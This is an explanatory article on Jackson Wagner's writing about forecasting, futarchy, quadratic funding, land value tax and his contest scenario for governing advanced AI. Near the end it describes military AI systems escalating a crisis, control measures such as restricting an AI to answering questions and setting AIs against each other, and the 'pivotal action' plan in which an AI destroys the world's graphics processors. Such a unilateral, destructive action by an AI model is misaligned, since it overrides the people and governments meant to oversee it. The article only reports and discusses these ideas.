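# Jackson Wagner's writing on AI governance, forecasting and institutional design

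## Wagner's career, contest entries and videos

Jackson Wagner is an American essayist and scriptwriter who writes mostly about the institutions through which a society makes decisions, such as voting rules, markets, taxes and legal arrangements, and how people might improve them. He came to the subject from engineering. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, he introduces himself as an engineer at Xona Space Systems, which is working on a new generation of satellite navigation. He later became a scriptwriter for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated explainers and stories, and still gave that as his occupation in 2026. He also has a Substack newsletter, Nuka Zaria, and a personal site where he writes about puzzle videogames, among other things.

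Many of his essays are on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and the Forum is its main public discussion site, where members post essays, vote on them and debate them in the comments. Two of the movement's concerns, existential risk and AI alignment, appear in nearly everything Wagner writes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. People in the movement consider a powerful, misaligned AI an existential risk, alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

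Two of Wagner's LessWrong comments briefly show why someone with those worries would spend his time on voting systems. Another user had raised the idea of starting a nuclear war to hold back AI. Wagner replied that a war would only delay the problem and would probably leave civilization in a worse position to solve it. He preferred to restrict the world's supply of computing hardware, by military means if necessary, and to use the time gained for alignment research, the enhancement of human intelligence, and better tools of government such as prediction markets (markets in contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that prices serve as forecasts). He called the whole plan a longshot. It is also awkwardly circular, because governments would already need much of the competence he hopes to build in order to agree on a worldwide limit on hardware. In his contest scenario, by contrast, institutions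 improve first and agreement on AI follows.

### What he has published

Wagner published eighteen posts on the EA Forum between June 2021 and March 2024, including long essays, short questions to other users and notices of other people's work. The main ones are below, along with his two prize-winning contest entries. The score is the Forum's tally of readers' votes.

| Date | Work | Type or organiser | Result or score |
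|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2021 | *Nuclear Strategy in a Semi-Vulnerable World* | Essay | 28 |
| 26 October 2021 | *X-Risk, Anthropics, & Peter Thiel's Investment Thesis* | Essay | 50 |
| 29 October 2021 | *The Toba Supervolcanic Eruption* | EA Forum Creative Writing Contest | One of three second prizes ($3,000); score 55 |
| 25 December 2021 | *Longtermism in 1888* | Short essay | 108 |
| 18 May 2022 | *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* | Fiction | 20 |
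| 2022 | *Peace Through Prophecy*, with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley | Future of Life Institute worldbuilding contest | Second place; about 150 submissions, twenty finalists |
| 15 August 2022 | *Radio Ads Against Cousin Marriage in LMIC* (low- and middle-income countries) | Proposal for a new charitable cause | 27 |
| 18 July 2023 | *Charter Cities* | Essay | 24 |
| 18 February 2024 | *What if we could redesign society from scratch?* | Post presenting a Rational Animations video | 13 |

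The table omits his two most popular posts because neither is really an essay. In one, he asked people living on grants how they arrange their finances and careers (159 points). In the other, a two-minute note, he asked whether the movement could make use of a news story about Elon Musk and world hunger (133 points). His pieces on institutions did far worse, and his fiction about governance and alignment received one comment. The scores are poor evidence about quality, because votes mostly measure attention and a twelve-minute piece of fiction takes more effort to read than a question. But they suggest that his favourite subject had a small audience, even on a site with many readers inclined to like it.

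He is far more prolific as a commenter, with 381 comments on his profile, and they include some of his better arguments. One responds to a post about Christians who expected the imminent return of Christ. In the post, believers who went on living ordinary lives ended up looking wiser than those who staked everything on it, an obvious parallel with people who reorganise their careers around AI. Wagner's counterexamples were Muhammad's early followers, the physicists who left their universities to build the atomic bomb, and the programmers who were still working on anonymous digital cash in the mid-2000s. All of these were already known successes when he picked them, so they show that such bets sometimes succeed but not how often. His closing aside helps his case more, because it suggests the bet could be worth making without very good odds. He points out that AI safety researchers are employable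 people in a rich world and could earn a living even if all their predictions failed.

By 2026 the risk from AI was front-page news, and Wagner was considering why the change had come so fast. One possible explanation was a preference cascade, in which people start to voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. Wagner thought that most of the public were simply learning about an unfamiliar issue, while a larger share of influential people were changing their minds or speaking up for the first time. He offered this as a guess and cited no survey. In the same period he answered readers' questions about what would happen if GPS failed and promised another post on the military side.

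### The two prizes

Wagner's *The Toba Supervolcanic Eruption*, published on the last day for entries, won a second prize in the Forum's creative writing contest as the highest-scoring nonfiction entry. The rules provided for two second prizes, with one reserved for nonfiction if a story came first. After a story won and two more tied for second, the judges added a third second prize for Wagner's piece, as they explained in *Creative Writing Contest*, the post that named the winners. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind the Forum, contributed $10,000 in prizes and a donor, Owen Cotton-Barratt, added $12,000, according to the announcement, *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*. Fifteen pieces won money, but the judges did not say how many were entered.

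The essay opens, under the heading *A Tenuous Thread*, with a genetic estimate that humanity had an "effective population" of about 10,000 between a million and half a million years ago. Wagner converts this abstract figure into roughly 50,000 living people. He then describes the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago. Average temperatures fell by around six degrees Celsius within a year, rainfall dropped by a quarter, and ash dimmed the sun for five years or more. Wagner follows an imagined wanderer through the famine. A mirage of all the cities that humans would later build appears above the savannah, and it brightens or fades with the wanderer's chances of survival.

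Wagner uses that mirage to argue that the survival of those few people mattered far more than they could have known, because everything after them would have been lost had they died. Wagner then says that people alive today are in the same position towards a future that could be larger still. The difference is that humanity could now survive a supervolcano, and the danger comes mainly from its own weapons and technologies. Wagner ends by referring readers to *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and to other introductions to effective altruism.

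Much of the argument assumes that it is a loss if people who might have lived never come to exist. Wagner conveys this moral premise through the image of the flickering skyline but never defends it. Some philosophers reject it because they think an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. They would agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but not that it would be terrible for people who were never born. A reader who shares their view may find the image moving but will not accept the conclusion Wagner draws from it.

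The prehistory is also less certain than the prose suggests. Wagner grants that genetic methods cannot detect population crashes lasting only a few generations, so the long record of a small population is weak evidence of what Toba did. The starving wanderer is a reconstruction based on what models imply about the climate. One number also seems wrong. Wagner says almost a million people are alive today for every survivor of the catastrophe, which implies only eight or nine thousand survivors, but his own figure of 50,000 would make the ratio nearer 160,000 to one. Perhaps he used the effective population by mistake, or had a lower figure in mind for the aftermath. None of this affects the moral point. It may be fairer to judge a piece like this by its effect on readers, and one later wrote that they came back to the image of the early human and the flickering cities after spending too long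 on tricky philosophy.

Wagner's second prize was for a much larger project, *Peace Through Prophecy*, which he entered with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley in a 2022 contest run by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The $100,000 contest asked for plausible and hopeful futures in which people live alongside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Wagner put the number of submissions at about 150, from which the institute chose twenty finalists. *Peace Through Prophecy* describes a future in which governments adopt better ways of making decisions and can therefore agree on a safe path to advanced AI.

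Before the contest was decided, Wagner wrote a guide to the finalists for the EA Forum, in which he said he was free to play favourites and called his own entry the best. He compared one entry, by a seven-person team with backgrounds in AI governance, to a United Nations report. In another, humanity settles its long-term aims by building hive minds in orbit around the sun. An illustrated comic depicted government by sortition, the choice of officials by lot, and a Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" taking over from today's states. Although the contest asked for hopeful futures, Wagner praised one entry for its pessimism about human motives and leading institutions, which fits his own starting point that present institutions are not up to the job.

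*Peace Through Prophecy* took second place. The Future of Life Institute later made a podcast, *Imagine a World*, about eight of the imagined futures. The first episode featured Wagner's team, and the host, Guillaume Riesen, interviewed Wagner and Oatley. The prize shows that the judges found the team's world imaginative and coherent, but a fiction contest can't test whether its institutions would work.

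### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website on which users estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. It has also run contests for what it calls Fortified Essays, which combine forecasts with an argument because readers can't tell from a probability alone what is pushing it up or down or what anyone should do about it. One of these was the *Szilard Fortified Essay Contest* (2021), on nuclear risk. By November 2021, 151 users had made 3,503 forecasts on 113 nuclear questions. Entrants had to draw on at least three of those forecasts in 750 to 1,500 words and answer a set question, such as how a war with hundreds of detonations might start by 2050. The five prizes totaled $1,000.

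The format can also reveal faults in the forecasts. In a sister contest on AI, which drew more than twenty entries, one of the four winners found that the Metaculus community expected a gradual transition to transformative AI on questions about the economy or science in general, but an abrupt one on questions directly about AI (Metaculus, *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*). Wagner was not among the winners.

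Wagner himself used Metaculus on a smaller scale, in LessWrong comments. Before the winter of 2021–22, he cited a Metaculus forecast for Virginia to argue that the coming flu season would be about half as intense as normal, with flu-like illness peaking at around 4% instead of 8%. There had been almost no flu the previous winter, and he suggested, as speculation, that two light seasons in a row might set up a very heavy one. He wondered whether the public would then demand lockdowns for flu or lose patience with lockdowns altogether.

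The other comment is about how people should state their predictions. A LessWrong user had proposed that forecasters give a whole distribution where they can, and used the example of three people predicting a candidate's share of the vote with normal distributions. The first expects 50.67% with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second 54% with a standard deviation of 3, and the third 58% with a standard deviation of 6. Each mean is about 1.33 standard deviations above the 50% needed to win, so all three give the candidate a 91% chance of winning. But they expect very different vote shares, and a result of 58% would count heavily against the first forecast while matching the third.

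Wagner liked the idea but thought the arithmetic was too much to ask of someone writing a blog post, so he wanted software to do it. Prediction markets could copy the Metaculus tool that lets a user drag a distribution into shape, and then show what that belief implies for a yes-or-no bet. Blogging platforms could prompt writers in the same way. In many of his comments on forecasting, he takes the value of the method for granted and asks what would get ordinary people to use it.

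### Videos

Wagner made at least one video of his own, about the puzzle game *The Witness*. Part of it discusses a 1971 passage by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner wrote that, on the traditional view, a person is free because nothing causes his behaviour, and so he deserves blame for his wrongs and admiration for his achievements. He argued that each time science finds a cause of behaviour in the environment, some of the blame and credit moves there. He then asked who is to construct this controlling environment, and for what purpose.

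In the video, Wagner contrasts this with a quotation from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and treats the pair as a conflict between looking at society from the individual up and from social theory down. He thinks there must be some way to combine them, because social influences are clearly powerful and people are clearly capable of deliberate, principled choice. This is an incomplete answer to Skinner, because it affirms both halves of the problem without answering the question about the designer.

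His work for Rational Animations comes closer to that question. The studio makes its own films and has advertised on the EA Forum that it also takes commissions, including for scripts that distil research. In February 2024, Wagner presented its video on charter cities on the Forum, seven months after publishing his own essay on the subject. A charter city is a new city with legal autonomy to try its own laws and institutions, which makes it a very literal case of constructing the environment. The prospect of competition attracts Wagner, who hoped in a Forum comment that such cities would try out new policies and that their example would press existing countries to serve their citizens better.

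## The institutional reforms he favours

In one EA Forum comment, Wagner arranged political causes by how "systemic" he thought they were. They ranged from campaigns for single policies, such as adding iodine to salt or getting rid of lead paint, through broader agendas like denser housing and more skilled immigration, to changes in how a society makes decisions. He considered prediction markets and quadratic funding "some of the most promising areas for really big systemic change", and he knew of no large organisation that campaigned for either.

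The case for starting there is that a better method of choosing laws could improve every later choice, including choices about dangers nobody has foreseen, while a successful campaign for one law produces only that law. Wagner also doubts that present governments would act on good advice if they had it. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and he takes the muddled response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments can't yet cope with something as strange as advanced AI. However, the benefits of a better process are much harder to measure than those of iodised salt. Wagner partly concedes this when he says that, in many of the broader areas, he has never heard anyone recommend a standout charity.

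He also thinks effective altruists interpret "improving institutional decision-making" too narrowly, since they usually take it to mean gaining influence inside existing institutions. Wagner would keep that work and add small experiments outside those institutions, in charter cities and experimental communities, where a failure harms few people and reformers don't have to persuade a parliament first.

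### Prediction markets and futarchy

In an example from Pew Research Center, a "yes" contract that pays $1 if an event happens is priced at 40 cents, which represents a 40% chance of the event. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. People with good information have a reason to trade because they tend to win money from people with bad information.

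Futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, uses such prices to choose policies. His motto for it, according to LessWrong, is "Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs". Voters settle on a measure of national welfare, such as an index from 0 to 100 that combines income, life expectancy and other things they care about. When someone proposes a law, two markets open. Both trade a contract that pays one cent for each point on the index in five years, but trades in one market count only if the law passes, and trades in the other only if it fails.

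Suppose the contract trades at 62 cents in the "passes" market and 58 cents in the "fails" market. Traders expect the index to be four points higher with the law, so the law passes. The exchange reverses every trade in the "fails" market and returns the money, while trades in the "passes" market stand. Someone who bought at 62 cents makes three cents a contract if the index reaches 65 after five years, and loses two if it reaches only 60. In Wagner's contest scenario, the United States has a government of roughly this kind.

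### Quadratic funding and land value tax

Quadratic funding is a rule for sharing out a matching fund among public projects. The economist Glen Weyl, who helped to devise it under the name "liberal radicalism", talks about that idea in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts it receives:

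total = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

The square roots of a hundred $1 gifts add up to 100, which is squared to give the project $10,000. The donors gave $100 of that, and the fund adds the other $9,900. A single gift of $100 has a square root of 10, so the project gets $100 and the fund adds nothing. With four gifts of $25, the project gets $400.

The formula is meant to help fund things like parks, which benefit many people a little, so that nobody has much reason to pay. If a hundred donors have each given $1, a small extra gift from any one of them raises the total funding by about 100 times as much. A donor should therefore give more as long as another $100 spent on the park is worth at least $1 to him. If everyone reasons this way, giving stops when another dollar spent on the park is worth one cent to each of the hundred donors. Their combined benefit then equals the dollar spent, so the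 amount of funding is efficient.

The same arithmetic makes cheating profitable. A person who splits $100 among a hundred fake accounts collects $9,900 in matching money, so the organisers have to check identities. Their fund is also limited, and once they scale down the matches to fit it, the neat result no longer holds exactly.

Georgism is the view that governments should tax the value of land and leave buildings and work untaxed. Wagner calls himself "a huge georgist" and hopes the tax would encourage better use of land and fairer, faster development. For example, suppose two lots each have land worth $200,000, but one has an $800,000 apartment building on it and the other is empty. An ordinary property tax of 1% takes $10,000 a year from the first owner and $2,000 from the second. A 3% tax on land alone takes $6,000 from each. It raises the same $12,000, but building no longer increases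 an owner's tax bill, and the owner of the empty lot has a stronger reason to build or sell. The tax also can't reduce the supply of land, because nobody produces land.

Existing owners pay for the change, however. If investors want a return of 5%, a lot that brings in $10,000 a year sells for $200,000. With a permanent 3% tax on its value, the same lot sells for $125,000. Whoever owns it when the government announces the tax loses $75,000, and the revenue falls along with the price. Assessors also need to value land separately from the building on it, although the two usually sell together.

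### Voting rules and charter cities

Wagner has said that he wishes there were more groups like the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. Under this method, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If 40 of 100 voters favour A, 35 favour B and 25 favour C, A wins an ordinary election. But if all of C's supporters also accept B, and 20 of B's supporters accept C, approval voting gives B 60 marks, C 45 and A 40. Voters still have to judge tactically how far down their order of preference to mark.

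Liquid democracy lets people vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, and withdraw the delegation at any time. A member who trusts a friend on taxes but not on schools can delegate their vote to the friend for a tax bill, then take it back for a school bill. The danger is that a few famous delegates gather enormous power, although they can lose it quickly if people withdraw their delegations.

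Charter cities would let people test whole sets of laws at once, on residents and firms that chose to move there. Wagner has complained that Forum members treat them only as a way to speed up economic growth, when he cares at least as much about the institutions they could try out. The cities are imperfect experiments, because the people who choose to move are unusual and a good site can make a mediocre charter look successful. The host country can also revoke a city's autonomy.

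### Why no country has adopted prediction markets

In a newsletter looking back at 2021, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave a gloomy history of American attempts to use forecasts in government, from an intelligence analyst's failed proposal in 1964 to a regulator's expulsion of the crypto exchange Polymarket. Wagner agreed with the history in a comment, but asked why every other country had failed too. He offered several explanations, each with a different lesson for advocates.

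| Wagner's explanation | What advocates should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Elites in different countries share a culture and reject the same ideas | Win over that elite, advise governments outside it, or build separate institutions with cryptocurrency and charter cities |
| Prediction markets offend universal human biases, for instance by holding leaders to their word | Start from exchanges such as Kalshi, since people already tolerate stock markets, and avoid leaders who could veto the idea |
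| Nearly all the advocates live in English-speaking countries | Fund advocacy in places like Taiwan, Singapore and India until one government accepts |
| Governments are often incompetent and reform is hard | Keep trying, with more people and money |
| The product lacks some crucial feature | Find it, perhaps by making markets easier for companies to run, cutting fees, or investing the stakes in shares so that traders as a group can gain |

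Wagner attributed the first idea to Hanson and found it a bit conspiratorial. Sempere thought ordinary government failure and an unfinished product the most plausible. Britain is a useful test because law and advocacy were both favourable there. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* points out that such markets are completely legal in the country, yet few exist. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, pushed for forecasting in government, but by Sempere's account officials turned this into an inoffensive platform whose questions affected no decisions. So neither legalisation nor a senior champion is enough, which makes it doubtful that advocacy groups in Taiwan or Singapore would do much better.

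Another reply to the newsletter pointed out a more basic difficulty, that an official gains little from hearing that an event has a 30% chance because he needs to know how his own choice would change that figure. Conditional markets are meant to estimate this, and Wagner asked Sempere about Hanson's plan to start with companies. Hanson wanted markets in the share prices of Fortune 500 firms, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. Getting them running would cost about $1 million, according to notes of a conversation with him published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. This is about as favourable a setting as futarchy could have, because a departure is easy to verify and share prices react quickly.

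### Vaintrob's objections

A commenter on Wagner's contest scenario responded by citing a 2021 essay by Lizka Vaintrob on the issues with futarchy. Vaintrob, then an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concluded that effective altruists should not spend resources on promoting futarchy.

Vaintrob first objects that people will learn to game whatever index the voters choose. If gross domestic product makes up much of the index, a law that makes everyone spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills would raise the index and pass. Survey questions about happiness are closer to what people care about, but companies could bribe the pollsters or run campaigns to change how people answer. She also expects rich people's beliefs to count for more than poor people's, because rich people can bet more. Traders who asked poor people what they know about poverty policy would win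 money from traders who didn't, but she doubts that this would correct the whole bias.

Buying a policy outright by manipulating the market would be expensive. In Vaintrob's example, a market has a $100,000 subsidy and traders will accept a 10% return, so they are ready to commit about $1 million to correcting the price. A manipulator would need to spend at least as much, and a badly wrong price would attract more traders to bet against the manipulator. Hanson relies on traders responding this way, but Vaintrob replies that they might mistake the manipulator's money for information and follow it.

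Her point about time is the most awkward for Wagner, because the system would tend to neglect existential risk, and concern about that risk is his main reason for wanting better institutions. Few traders will wait decades to be proved right, so a policy that raised welfare for 20 years and then ruined the country for a century might well pass. Traders also couldn't collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Voters could add an expert panel's estimate of catastrophic risk to the index, as Vaintrob suggests, but then the panel would be assessing the risk, which the market was supposed to do.

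The incentive to trade is weak even over five years. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), from the newsletter of the play-money site Manifold, describes a conditional contract priced at 50% that a trader thinks should be at 80%, with an even chance that the exchange cancels the bet. The trader's expected gain over the whole period is 30%, while a savings account at 4% would earn about 22% with no risk.

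Hanson generally defends futarchy by arguing that critics compare it with an ideal. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he says that half of another critic's ten objections would apply to any system of government. This is a fair reply to worries about gaming and short-sightedness, which are already common among politicians. But Vaintrob does compare futarchy with flawed democracies. She thinks a badly built futarchy could turn into rule by the rich, while bad democracies are more often just inefficient.

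Her position is closer to Wagner's than her conclusion suggests. She would support trials that people can stop and learn from, and she likes the idea of using conditional markets to inform voters. That covers many of the small experiments he has in mind. But small trials can't show how futarchy would hold up when a single decision is worth billions to somebody.

### Correlation and effect

Another objection would apply even if every trader were honest and patient. The blogger Dynomight (2025) argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price gives the probability of an outcome if a policy happens, P(A|B), when a government needs the probability if it enacts the policy, P(A|do(B)). For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to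 smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little. A trader pricing a contract on their deaths would rightly take their wealth and weight into account.

In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander (2026) considers a hypothetical in which the country might strike oil before the next election. An oil strike would raise growth and help the incumbent Republicans.

| | No oil (75% chance) | Oil (25% chance) |
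|---|---|---|
| Growth if Democrats win | 5% | 10% |
| Growth if Republicans win | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% |

Democratic policies add three points of growth whether or not there is oil. There is oil in 37.5% of the futures in which Republicans win, but in only 6.25% of those in which Democrats win. The conditional markets therefore forecast growth of about 3.9% under Republicans and 5.3% under Democrats, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 points. If the Democrats' real advantage were one point instead of three, the markets would forecast higher growth under Republicans, and anyone following them would choose the wrong party.

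Dynomight uses an example with two coins to answer a seemingly natural objection, that hidden causes like oil can't affect futarchy's decisions because market prices determine them. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds the bets on the other. Suppose traders learn the truth about B before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price rises and buyers collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and buyers get their money back. Nobody can lose by buying B for less than $1, so its early price climbs far above A's, although A is the better coin. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market, and the price of B went to about 90%.

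Dynomight gives a short proof that changing the payouts doesn't help. When a low price cancels the bets, a trader's earnings can't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Two people who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount, so no one can tell from the price which of them is right.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. He blames the bias on a sequence in which people read the price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He recommends avoiding that sequence by letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when the decision is about to be made. If nobody knows when that will be, he would hold a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise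 accept. Some proposals would then fail by chance, so failure would be a weaker sign of hidden bad news.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias survives even with rational traders and perfect supporting institutions, and that traders will favour a harmful policy if its approval suggests the country is doing well. Alexander proposes a second set of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, and in his example the full three-point gap reappears. The method still fails if something hidden on that day affects both the vote and the economy.

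Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a board that votes on a fixed date, but they are much harder to meet in a legislature, where news arrives daily and ministers know secrets they are not allowed to trade on. Dynomight would still like more conditional markets, but thinks people should treat them with the same suspicion as any other observational statistics.

### Trials of futarchy

Manifold users also used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, their opponent, a user called Tumbles, locked in a move. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. The match shows that people can run the procedure, but choosing moves at random would have given Manifold an even chance of winning.

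The trials with real money are mostly in cryptocurrency, where organisations such as MetaDAO and Optimism have begun to use futarchy-style markets for grants or rule changes. They have an easier job than a government because they can measure success by the price of their own token. Even so, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes ways for a proposer to push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. Its remedies require human reviewers, so the markets can't yet run on their own.

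### Starting from the exchanges

Wagner's suggestion of building on exchanges such as Kalshi has been tested on a much larger scale. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $1.9 billion in May 2025. It reached $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, according to Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) gives a slightly lower July total of $50.6 billion, including $37.7 billion on Kalshi. The investment firm a16z crypto put the whole industry's volume at $123.6 billion in October, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026).

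Such figures can exaggerate the money at stake. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) explains that volume counts potential payouts, so someone who spends $10 on a hundred contracts at ten cents adds $100 to the total. On Sunday 13 September, American football made up 59% of volume. In January, when people on Polymarket were also betting on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week, Alexander had put sports' share at 81% on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

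Political trading is small by comparison. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) found that trading on the midterms came to $2.7 billion over the whole cycle. Only $174 million of this was in the category that includes referendums, the nearest thing to a bet on policy, and that category also covers state and local races.

The growth has costs that Wagner's comment did not consider. In *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, Gouker (2026) writes that in November 2026 New York City Council investigators reported deceptive marketing aimed at young users and disproportionate losses among young people and individual account holders. Alexander, who used to predict that large prediction markets would revolutionise society, now regrets whatever part he played in spreading this kind of gambling. He still values the forecasts, such as one in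 January that gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of soon losing power. But most news reports ignored that market, and he could not name any decision it had changed.

Wagner was right that the public would accept prediction markets as a kind of financial exchange, which counts against the idea that ordinary people find them abhorrent. Leaders may still dislike them, since the boom did not require any government or company to act on a price. The better-supported explanation, which he mentioned under the missing feature, is that Hanson has had difficulty finding a customer who will pay for information. Wagner noted in the same comment that, without such a customer, markets drift towards emotional subjects like sports. The questions Alexander would like to see include whether looser building rules lower rents, and by how much. That question would take years to settle, and somebody would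 probably have to subsidise the market to keep traders interested.

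## His scenario for governing advanced AI

In *Peace Through Prophecy*, Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley apply these reforms to the problem that worries him most. The story ends well partly because the contest they wrote it for required a hopeful future. In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute told entrants to set their worlds in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. The world had to have avoided major war and other global catastrophes, and its future had to look bright. The institute also asked for a timeline with at least two events in every year from 2022, so entrants had to explain how their world came about.

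Several readers of the announcement thought no plausible story could satisfy all these rules. One expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI, and doubted that today's powers would still be in balance afterwards. An organiser replied that such a fast takeoff was not certain, citing a Metaculus forecast of about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than five years. That is a modest defence, since it leaves about an 80% chance of a faster takeoff, which would be much harder to fit to the rules.

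Another reader defended the rules with some arithmetic. Under one influential definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it first doubles in two years. If the technology that exists halfway through the eight-year doubling counts as AGI, four years of that doubling remain, and the two-year doubling adds two more. At least six years pass between AGI and the real upheaval. So the rules can work for someone who expects a slow takeoff and is willing to use the name AGI fairly early.

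The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worried that entrants would reach the happy ending by assuming good luck with things nobody controls, such as the difficulty of alignment or the chance of a useful warning. He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid-19. They would write about a milder virus and better masks, and policies based on their stories would fail. He wanted the characters' actions to produce the good outcome, however hard those actions were.

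### From Chinese provinces to the Delhi Accords

In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, Wagner (2022) sets the first step in 2024, when a Chinese campaign encourages local governments to automate their administration with AI. Most provinces make mild changes, similar to Estonia's online public services. A few let economic models adjust certain tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. The results are better than expected.

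Each reform then makes the next one easier. For instance, a new prediction market might indicate that Americans should replace the electoral college with a national popular vote. AI also makes planning and administration cheap, and neighbouring cities and rival powers copy whatever seems to produce growth.

China's provinces gain much more freedom. Provincial governors come to dominate the Central Committee, which is again the highest governing body. The United States adopts a form of futarchy. Americans still elect Congress, but it debates the welfare index, which includes life expectancy, social trust and GDP, instead of passing laws or budgets directly. Laws must also respect rights and be easy to understand. Europe is more cautious, but it develops open-source tools of government that countries such as Brazil and Indonesia adopt. Locally, land value taxes usually pay for quadratic funding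 of parks and libraries. People who share a religion or hobby use assurance contracts, pledges that bind only if enough others sign, to move together to a small town they choose.

AI remains unsafe at first. In the 2030s governments nationalise most of the top research organisations, but in their rush to monopolise the technology they pay too little attention to alignment. Armed forces adopt AI just as hastily. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture, and each redeployment provokes another. For about a day, China and the United States each believe the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. This is the "Flash Crash War", which Wagner compares to the stock market crash of 2010, when automated systems also reacted to one another too quickly. He adds that misalignment was not strictly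 the cause of the war.

The scare still makes the dangers of AI the world's main concern. Markets and AI-assisted analysts quickly identify alignment as the problem to solve, and in 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. The main provisions are:

- Governments nationalise the top AI laboratories and merge them into one Alignment Project, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
- They nationalise chip factories and supercomputer clusters and ban dangerous research, following the example of controls on uranium and long-range missiles.
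- They secure anything a hostile AI might exploit, such as nuclear command systems and the technology for synthesising viruses.
- Companies and individuals can use approved AI through an online interface, while the hardware and source code stay secure.
- The signatories protect rights, and they cap both inequality and the pace of economic growth so that countries have less to compete over.

Inside the Alignment Project, rival teams try different strategies and attack one another's work. They also put several safeguards on the same system, such as limiting it to answering questions without long-term plans and setting pairs of AIs against each other. By 2045, a few slightly superhuman systems with strictly limited capacity work on medicine and AI safety. The hardest problem is still unsolved, and the teams hope a limited superintelligence will help them take the next step safely.

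The 2038 crisis is odd because Wagner needed a shock big enough to move two superpowers to act, but the contest rules didn't allow a war. The incident terrifies both countries for a day and then ends in talks. That is very good luck, and Kokotajlo had listed warning shots among the things an author can't honestly arrange.

The cap on growth is also hard to believe. Wagner describes the economy of 2045 as "preposterously hot", which suggests that the cap is either very high or not working. In a later, undated comment about conservation, posted by April 2026, he imagined AGI doubling civilisation's economic footprint every few years and thought there might be strong incentives to go fast even in a utopian scenario. If so, every signatory would have an ongoing reason to break the cap.

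### Plan A and Plan B

Wagner's scenario rests on the argument that civilisation is not ready for powerful AI. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he points to fractious politics, lawless competition between states and the fumbled response to pandemics. His main evidence is Covid-19, which he describes by quoting the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's phrase "x-risk on easy mode". The world had decades of warning, everyone understood what a virus was, the danger grew over months in plain view, and the countermeasures were cheap. The world might have none of these advantages against a misaligned AI, so governments that mishandled Covid-19 will probably mishandle that threat too.

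This is good evidence that governments are slow to act on warnings, but weaker evidence for Wagner's particular remedies. Gwern grants that some places halted the virus, and they did so with ordinary ministries and parliaments. Their success shows that governments can do much better than most did, but it gives no reason to think the others failed for lack of prediction markets.

Wagner next considers what he calls Plan A, the strategy he found most common on LessWrong. Under this plan, researchers build an aligned superintelligence, then use it for a "pivotal action" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that makes tiny machines to melt the world's graphics processors. Wagner thinks Plan A is decent because it requires little beyond solving alignment, which nearly every good outcome requires anyway. But it works less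 well if AI improves smoothly and many groups have systems of similar strength, since no single group could then act decisively.

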